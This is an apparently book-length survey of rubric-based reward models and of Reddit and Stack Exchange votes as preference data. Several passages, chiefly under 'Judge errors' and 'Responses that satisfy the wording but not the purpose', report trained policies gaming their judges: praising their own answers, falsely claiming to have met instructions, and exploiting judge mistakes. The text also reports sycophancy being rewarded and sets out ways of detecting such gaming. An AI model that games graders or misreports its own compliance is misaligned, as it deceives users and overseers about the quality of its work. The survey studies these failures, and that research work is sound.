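*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why rubrics that sound reasonable may be of little use. Language models tend to fill them with generic qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that both responses in a close pair often have. The team tested this on RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs with human-written rubrics. The open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B picked the better response 55.2% of the time without a rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote and 83.1% with the human-written ones.

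To close this gap, the team built a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs. They learned a weight of zero or more for each criterion and trained a small network to select the criteria relevant to a prompt. In each round, a language model also wrote new criteria for the pairs that the current bank got wrong or barely got right. The same judge reached 82.8% with six criteria per prompt from this bank. It still scored much lower on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human rubrics, which the team attributes to rare distinctions such as when to refuse.

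A bad rubric can make a reward model less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to reason about a pair of responses and choose the better one, then gave them rubrics written by their own base models. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the model based on Tülu 3, but rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the one based on Qwen3.

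The effect depended heavily on the quality of the rubric. For 300 pairs, GPT-5 rated several rubrics by how well they captured the request and separated the chosen response from the rejected one. The Qwen3 model was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated rubric and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. Part of this difference comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by whether they favoured the chosen response.

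Kawabata and Sugawara trained one model to write helpful rubrics and a reward model to identify and ignore misleading ones. To get training data, they sampled 16 rubrics for each pair and kept the one that moved the base model furthest towards the correct choice and the one that moved it furthest away. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for Tülu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3. The Qwen3 result matches the ordinary reward model's accuracy with rubrics from a model four times larger. For Tülu 3, those larger-model rubrics gave 70.4%, so the method recovered only a small part of the possible gain.

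Liu and Wang object to extracting rubrics from comparisons. If both responses in a pair ignore the user's word limit, for example, comparing them will not show that the limit matters. They therefore give their rubric writer only the request. On instruction-following prompts, its criteria matched expert criteria better than those of a rubric writer trained on comparisons. It scored 46.3, against 34.9 for the other, on a measure that combines the share of expert criteria found and the share of generated criteria that match.

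They then trained their rubric writer further, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to the preferred response. Average accuracy on preference pairs rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the match with expert criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. This is a problem if the rubric supplies the reward during training, because the policy may start to break a requirement that every response in the original pairs happened to meet.

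### Training results

In the main *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with rubrics written by GPT-4o and o3-mini. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Compared with training on the judge's grade alone, the best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

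GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so the larger gain there may partly come from learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses rubric scores to make labels. The team took 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations. For each request, small models wrote responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways a response could fail, writing each as a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then graded two new responses 25 times on each question, and the team averaged the grades. Where a program could check a requirement, such as a minimum number of commas, the team averaged the program's result with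 the model's grade.

The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used them for direct preference optimisation. For comparison, it used two leading reward models, and the same large judge without a checklist, to label pairs from the same source of requests. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general chat quality.

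| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge with UltraFeedback's four aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a rubric | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
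| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is too broad for these results. Checklists were best on the three instruction-following tests and were the only source of labels to improve all five scores, but Skywork was better on both chat tests. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same judge and nearly the same prompt. In that comparison, the checklist helped on every test.

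The checklist scores were less accurate than the specialised reward models on most of RewardBench, even though training on the checklist scores produced models that followed instructions better. Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five grades per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

### Missing criteria

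A policy isn't penalized for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that mentions it and adds an irrelevant fact about acids.

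The team also proves a limit on how much an incomplete rubric can change training. If the true reward is a weighted sum of all relevant criteria and the judge grades the listed criteria correctly, leaving out the others changes the training update by at most an amount proportional to their total weight.

The remedy is to add criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. This yields about eight new criteria per prompt. Adding them improved results by up to 8% over the human-written rubrics alone.

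Mahmoud and colleagues found that a reliable judge can't compensate for missing criteria. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward including a piece of information, and a longer response that makes more claims will meet more of these. The link between those criteria and the decline in the other qualities is only a correlation, but it fits the way the rubrics reward content.

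### Wrong weights

Rubric weights are often arbitrary. Gunjal and colleagues assigned 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls in the weighted-sum version of their method. In one experiment, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% without the pitfalls. Average scores on one benchmark may therefore depend little on the exact weights, though this doesn't rule out serious errors on individual prompts, such as a dangerous dose.

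The sign of a weight is easier to get wrong than its size. A science rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published assigns a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake. Applied literally, that weight would penalise answers for avoiding the mistake. Their own training used positive weights for such criteria, but anyone reusing the published weights would have to notice the wrong sign.

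People may find it easier to compare examples than to give numbers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) starts with every possible weighting and uses a person's choices to rule some out. If a parent prefers response A in the fever example, the weight on the correct dose must be greater than the other two combined, which rules out weights of 5, 3 and 2. If no weighting fits all of someone's choices, a weighted sum can't represent that person's judgement.

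Another approach is to estimate the weights from a large number of rankings and then correct them. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long document on how they should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, and the team used 89 that were relevant to its experiments. Three open-weight models each scored responses on these criteria and ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The team then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings, using this AI feedback as preference data instead of human judgments.

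The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. In an ordinary reward model, a tendency to reward sycophancy would be hidden among billions of parameters, but here the team could see the positive weight and replace it with a penalty.

To separate sycophancy from justified agreement, the judge compared each response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checked whether the substance had changed. The team fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. It then asked each model to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties for sycophancy made the difference between the two ratings smaller, including for kinds of text left out of training.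 Some difference remained, partly because the judge's sycophancy scores contained errors.

Gaebler and colleagues also propose a general safeguard: constraining the sign of each weight before fitting. Weights on desirable behaviours can't fall below zero, and weights on undesirable ones can't rise above it. The rankings still determine how much each criterion matters, but they can't make the model reward an undesirable behaviour. In the team's experiments, the constrained models gave similar results to the unconstrained ones.

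A rubric can also block a bias if none of its criteria capture it. The team altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric-based ones changed little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently but none for which jobs each should get. Some bias could still enter through other criteria that correlate with the stereotype. The team's training method, which picks from a fixed set of responses, also optimises the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

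### Judge errors on single criteria

Even when a rubric breaks a judgement into small questions, the judge can still answer them wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges, criterion by criterion, with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit that the panel did not.

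These errors become more common during training because the policy learns to cause them. At regular intervals, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked early on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its improvement.

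The team sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had not stated. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related topic but not the specific point. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, with nearly the same split among the three types. Writing a separate criterion for each requirement should help with the first type.

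A program can check some criteria more reliably than a language model can. Liu and Wang gave their judge a Python interpreter, which it used in 58.9% of its training examples. In one test, a user wanted the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times, and one response had 16 while the other had 13. A judge that only read the text preferred the wrong response every time, while the judge with Python counted the letters and chose correctly in all six runs. On pairs of responses that test such instructions, Liu and Wang's best 4-billion-parameter model was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an 8-billion-parameter rubric model without tools. But Python can't test whether an argument is persuasive, and larger reasoning models without tools still did better on several general benchmarks.

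### Disagreement between judges

Policies trained on the same rubrics can differ noticeably depending on which judge applies them. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Gunjal and colleagues' prompts and rubrics, using each of five judges in turn. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judges (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one (0.039).

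Averaging the grades of two judges worked less well than using the better judge alone. Policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, and a policy trained on the average of their grades scored 0.307. The team raised this to 0.347 by ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. It replaced the rewards for those responses with the average for the group, so that they had no effect on training.

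The team also gave more weight to confident judges, using the probability that each judge assigned to every grade from 1 to 5. A judge's weight is 1 / (1 + the variance of its grades). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a grade of 4, while another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined grade is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The best combination of both methods scored 0.364. On GPQA-Diamond the gain over the best single judge was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412.

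A judge that agrees with other judges can still be unsafe to train against. GPT-OSS-120B did well in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, but training a policy on its single overall grades in this experiment raised the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4.2% to 97%. With another judge, GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average response length by more than half, and the HealthBench score rose slightly.

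### Responses that satisfy the wording but not the purpose

Policies also learn to tailor their responses to the judge. In early experiments for the checklist study, the policy sometimes described the response it was supposed to write instead of writing it. The team added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without irrelevant material. Rezaei and colleagues describe policies that learned to praise their own responses with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which often raised the judge's score.

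Liu and Wang measured this behaviour in a policy trained with a rubric model that had no tools. Of its 541 responses on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as word limits, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Yet the share of prompts on which it met every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while its score on a general chat benchmark rose by 9.1 points. Each policy trained with their own tool-using judge made such a claim in at most two responses, since claiming to have met a word limit doesn't change the word count a tool measures.

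*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random error. Gaming occurs when training raises the contribution from bias while true quality stays flat or falls. True quality can't be observed directly, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different family. The warning sign is a gap that widens as training continues, so a judge that is always too generous by the same amount will not cause a false alarm.

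*Rubric Dropout* also proposes hiding a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its responses to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training, and developers could combine the two methods.

Checking for gaming with a panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a test that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. In all four training runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked,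 while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

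## Upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange

Readers have been ranking answers without pay for years on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums called subreddits, and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. When two answers to the same question have different scores, a developer can label the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected.

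A vote score is the net verdict of the readers who chose to vote, most of whom could see how others had already voted. Unlike chatbot users who click a thumbs-up, these readers usually didn't ask the question themselves. They also didn't have to read both of the answers being compared. People wrote most of the answers, whereas a reward model has to score text written by language models.

### What moves a vote score besides quality

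An answer posted early has more time to collect votes and may sit higher on the page, where more people see it. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* that position and presentation influence voters and that popular answers tend to become more popular. Scores also depend on audience size, so a score of 40 could be outstanding in a small subreddit and mediocre in a large one. Developers therefore only compare answers to the same question.

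Voters in different communities also reward different qualities. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, trained models to predict which of two Reddit comments had the higher score, then examined which qualities the models relied on in each of 45 subreddits. Verbosity mattered most in r/AskHistorians, sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance and supportiveness in a forum for people raised by narcissists. The individual effects are small. In the team's check against human judgements, verbosity had a correlation of 0.12 with votes in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in a forum for animated images.

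GPT-4o predicted the higher-scoring comment only 57.9% of the time on average, while a small reward model trained on each community's votes reached 80.9%. Much of what wins votes therefore seems to depend on each community's taste. Adding timing information raised the small model's accuracy to 83.7%. Both versions of the small model were trained on data from 2022. On comments from January 2023, accuracy fell to 56.2% without timing information and 68.0% with it.

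Readers can also upvote an opinion because they share it. Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect what is locally popular rather than what is desirable, and that models trained on them could reinforce ideological silos.

### Pre-training on forum votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early large-scale use of forum votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which they trained an ordinary language model on millions of easily collected public comparisons before fine-tuning it on a small set of carefully collected human preferences.

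The comparisons consisted of 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs were based on editors' decisions rather than votes. The "better" text was a passage after an editor had undone suspected vandalism, and the "worse" text was the version before the edit.

For Stack Exchange, the team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and one with 7 scores 3, so each further point takes about twice as many upvotes. If the asker had accepted the answer with 3 upvotes, both would score 3 and could not form a pair.

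Pre-training helped most when carefully labelled preferences were scarce. The team tested it on summary comparisons, on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, pre-training significantly improved average accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less. The tests had little in common with forum threads, so the models had learned something more general than which Stack Exchange answers are popular.

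The forum's exact ranking does not seem to be what transferred. Training only on which answer had more votes usually gave worse results than skipping the stage. The stage helped only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better answer, word by word. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the comparisons alone picks up trivial features, such as length.

The team also got better results by replacing each ranking with two simpler judgements. If answer A outscored answer B, the model learned to score A higher when it was labelled "good" than when it was labelled "bad", and to score B higher when it was labelled "bad". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate than one pre-trained on the rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the gap was about 2 points. The team's explanation is that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking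 when the next dataset ranks things differently.

### Stanford's timestamp rule

Askell and colleagues did not release their Reddit data. The best-known public collection is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and car repair. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues built it from subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful, fairly objective answers.

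SHP's main contribution is a rule that accounts for earlier comments having more time to collect votes. A pair enters the dataset only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. Suppose a comment posted at 09:00 ends with a score of 40, and one posted at 11:00 ends with 65. The later comment scored higher despite having two hours less to collect votes, so the rule counts it as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the 09:00 comment might have scored higher only because more people saw it, so the rule excludes the pair. One passage in the dataset's documentation reverses the order, but the overview and the data field definitions match the rule described here.

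Other filters removed edited posts, comments by moderators or by the person who asked, and comments that nobody upvoted. The team also used at most 50 comments per post, because posts with many comments yield a very large number of pairs.

As a side effect of the rule, every preferred comment in SHP is the later of the two, and people who answer late can read the earlier answers first. They may correct a mistake, add what is missing or joke about a previous comment. A reward model could learn to favour these features, and testing would not reveal the problem because the test pairs were selected by the same rule.

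A 3-billion-parameter model trained on all 18 subreddits picks the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, and its accuracy on individual subreddits ranges from 65% to 80%. UltraRM, trained only on GPT-4's labels, came within about four points of the overall figure. SHP's creators warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as a model trained on cooking questions that has to judge answers about cars.

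SHP's creators also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Most comments cite no sources, except in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. SHP is unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm because its creators avoided forums with toxic content.

### Herding

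Visible votes influence later voters. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on a social news site in which some contributions received a single planted vote and others received none. A planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users tended to correct them. The size of the effect varied with the topic and with whether voters were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies.

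The timestamp rule removes the advantage of being on the page for longer, but not the advantage of an early upvote. Suppose the 11:00 comment would have ended with a score of 36 without outside influence, below the other comment's 40. If a friend of the comment's author upvotes it within a minute and the average effect applies, it ends with 45 and enters the dataset as the preferred comment.

Herding also makes a large score weaker evidence than it appears. If 65 people voted after seeing a positive score, their votes are not 65 independent judgements. If the first readers tend to favour jokes or opinions they share, herding amplifies that bias, and collecting more posts will not remove the bias.

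### Votes on human answers, scores for AI answers

A reward model trained on votes may have to score kinds of text that were not in its training data. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model of 220 million parameters on Stack Exchange votes, then tested it on answers by GPT-4, ChatGPT and another chatbot to 500 difficult research questions. It agreed with the majority of human judges only 38.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the two answers came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, people preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, but the model agreed with the judges on only 28% of those pairs.

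The same model gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers to forum questions, though people preferred them to the most upvoted human answer 57% of the time. The team attributes this to differences in style, noise in the votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. A model trained only on relevant answers gets no signal to score irrelevant ones lower.

Adding other kinds of pairs fixed much of the problem. Some pairs matched a real answer with an answer to a different question. In others, ChatGPT wrote one answer using relevant search results and one without them, or inserted believable errors into a good answer. With all of these pairs, agreement rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The pairs with off-topic answers alone did not help on this test, and agreement did not pass 50% until the team added ChatGPT's answers.

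Askell and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. When they replaced the rejected Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model, pre-training transferred better to two tests that also contain model-written text.

### WorldPM

The largest published test of forum votes is *WorldPM*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team. They examined whether reward models keep improving as they train on more votes, as language models do with more text.

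They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows pairwise accuracy on human choices from Chatbot Arena, on tasks with checkable answers, and on two broader tests. It also includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for comparison.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena | Checkable tasks | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
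| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange was clearly the best forum, and its mathematics site alone worked about as well as the whole network. A difference in the tests probably explains the apparent conflict with SHP's warning about weak transfer. That warning came from predicting votes in another community, which depend partly on local taste. The WorldPM tests mostly involve picking the correct or more helpful response, and voters on a mathematics site probably care about those qualities as much as voters elsewhere.

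Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. Any two answers with different scores could form a pair, so unlike in SHP, an answer could be labeled the better one just because it was posted earlier and had more time to collect upvotes.

More votes helped with some kinds of judgement but not others:

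- On tests of spotting flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a polished answer to the wrong question, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- On tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tasks and got worse on others, while the smallest did not improve on any.
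- On subjective preferences, no model improved with more data, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena voters, NVIDIA's trained raters or GPT-4.

Model size may explain part of the poor result at Microsoft, where the model had less than a sixth as many parameters as the smallest model in WorldPM. The importance of size also fits Askell and colleagues' finding that small models gained nothing from forum data.

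The team suspects that style caused the flat results on subjective tests. As training went on, the reward models relied less on length, so they increasingly disagreed with labels that favoured long answers. After the team adjusted for length and formatting with a form of style control, the largest model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels. More training data still brought no improvement, so style can't be the whole explanation.

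In the paper, reliance on answer length weakened during training. Early on, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. It had quickly learned that longer answers usually win. For the rest of training, accuracy on the first group barely changed while accuracy on the second kept rising. Favoring longer answers fails on the second group, so the model must have learned better cues than length. Its choices still followed length more closely than the voters' choices did.

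This also affected which responses the models selected. When they picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt, the average length of their picks fell as training continued. Results on Arena-Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million pairs. The AlpacaEval judge has no such instruction, and the largest model's results there peaked at 600,000 pairs.

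### Forum votes followed by careful labels

WorldPM recommends using forum votes as a first stage of training, as Askell and colleagues did. The paper fine-tunes the 72-billion-parameter model on three public preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. Each cell shows style-adjusted accuracy, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow mixture (800,000) |
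|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Polished but flawed responses | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The forum stage helped most with the smallest dataset and helped little with safety. It also slightly improved predictions of Chatbot Arena choices, although more forum data alone had not. A model can't learn what chatbot users like from Stack Exchange votes, but training on the votes first seems to make those preferences easier to learn from a few thousand careful labels.

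The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with each of two reward models. Both reward models were trained on Alibaba's private preference data, but only one had gone through the forum stage first. The policy trained with that one scored higher on all five of Alibaba's internal tests, including 64.5 versus 56.6 on code and 78.1 versus 73.5 on creative writing. The gains on public tests were smaller, at 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and almost zero on AlpacaEval.

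Wang and colleagues had expected forum votes to need cleaning, so they used an existing reward model to remove pairs in which it scored the rejected answer higher. Filtering raised the Quora-trained model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4 to 84.9. Models trained only on the removed pairs scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their choices would have made them right about 80% to 84% of the time.

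The team concludes that the removed pairs show real human preferences and that developers shouldn't treat them as noise. That is hard to accept for a reward model meant to recognise good answers, because training on them made the models choose the worse response very consistently. A simpler reading is that many of these pairs are mislabelled, and that Stack Exchange has enough correctly labelled pairs to outweigh them.

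### Vote margins

A score of 100 against 10 seems more trustworthy than a score of 12 against 11. SHP's creators advise developers to consider keeping only pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score. When they did this with cooking questions and also limited each post to five pairs, the model became more accurate on most of the test data, despite training on fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues found that the vote margin had little effect on average accuracy. They divided Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by margin and trained a model on each. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 70.3% for a margin of 1 or 2 votes, 71.3% for 3 to 5, 71.3% for 6 to 10 and 70.7% for 11 or more. From the smallest margins to the largest, however, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2% on RewardBench and fell from 75.2% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

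The two findings can be reconciled. SHP's advice concerns the ratio between scores, while WorldPM used the difference, which groups 2 votes against 1 with 101 against 100. SHP's evaluation also measured how well a model predicts other Reddit votes. A wide margin is good evidence of what Reddit users liked, but weaker evidence of which answer is better, because herding and a large audience both widen the margin.

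Developers can also keep every pair and use the votes to soften its label. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, estimate the probability that the first response is better from its votes v₁ and the other's votes v₂:

P(first is better) = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c controls how many votes it takes to move the estimate away from 50%. With c = 1, a pair with 101 and 9 votes gets a label of 0.91, while one with 15 and 14 gets 0.52. In the Bradley-Terry loss, these labels correspond to score gaps of 2.32 and 0.06, whereas ordinary training would push both gaps as wide as possible.

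Cho and colleagues applied this to direct preference optimisation on SHP. An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Reddit questions rose from 42.1% with ordinary labels to 51.8% with vote-based ones. Much of this gain came from softening the labels rather than from using votes to do it, since an existing method that assumes the same 30% error rate for every pair reached 48.4%. With a smaller model, the vote-based labels raised the win rate by only half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

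The formula treats each vote as a choice between the two comments, but someone who upvoted the first may never have scrolled down to the second.

### The supply of new votes

Votes cost a developer nothing extra as long as people keep asking questions in public and the forums allow access to the data. Both conditions have weakened since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The decline is clearest on Stack Exchange, the source that worked best in WorldPM. Published estimates of how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow include 14% and 25%. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on the network's site for the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. AI assistants may not be the only cause there, because the cryptocurrency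 market also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump coincided with a 64% fall in questions.

Preference pairs probably become scarce faster than questions do, because a question can supply a pair only if it has at least two answers with different scores. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts had just one answer, even in the full archive.

The remaining questions are also harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to classify 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones grew from 15% to 54%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that this may make the site more valuable for research, since the remaining questions are longer and more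 informative. But new votes provide less and less data for training a reward model on the simple questions that people now ask chatbots.

Posting on Reddit has held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 advice forums with 90 hobby forums, where an AI can less easily replace other people. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The paper also repeats the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and finds apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies, so some reported declines may reflect trends already under way.

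AI-written answers are another concern, because people voting on them are no longer comparing one person's writing with another's. Stack Overflow banned them soon after ChatGPT's release, but Han and colleagues note that enforcement has been imperfect. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that by 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-written posts on Reddit had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. They found no extra rise for comments. Their method only detects differences between the two groups, so it would miss an increase that affected both equally.

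Access to the data has become more commercial. SHP uses Reddit comments collected under the site's general terms of use, without a written agreement. Li and colleagues describe the January 2023 collection they used as the last publicly available licensed Reddit dataset. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow the same year.

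Researchers therefore continue to rely on older votes. *LitBench* (2025) trains reward models for creative writing on stories posted to r/WritingPrompts before 2023 and keeps newer stories for its test set. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses both parts. Newer Reddit data remain available for some research, and Ibrahim and Zaki obtained posts and comments up to November 2025 from Arctic Shift, a public archive. A company may not have the right to train a commercial model on such data, however, since Reddit's terms leave ownership of each comment with its writer.

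## Thumbs and emoji reactions from chatbot users

Many chatbots let users react to a response with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji such as a heart. Usually only the person who made the request sees the response, and they have no other response to compare it with. A forum answer collects votes from many readers, who can compare it with other answers. Paid raters follow instructions and have to pick one of two responses, whereas chatbot users get no instructions and can ignore the buttons. Users also can't see how anyone else reacted, so their reactions avoid the herding that distorts forum votes.

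The user knows what the request was for, while a rater has to guess. For example, a job applicant can tell whether a cover letter fits their career. But users are often poor judges of accuracy, because people tend to ask questions they can't answer themselves.

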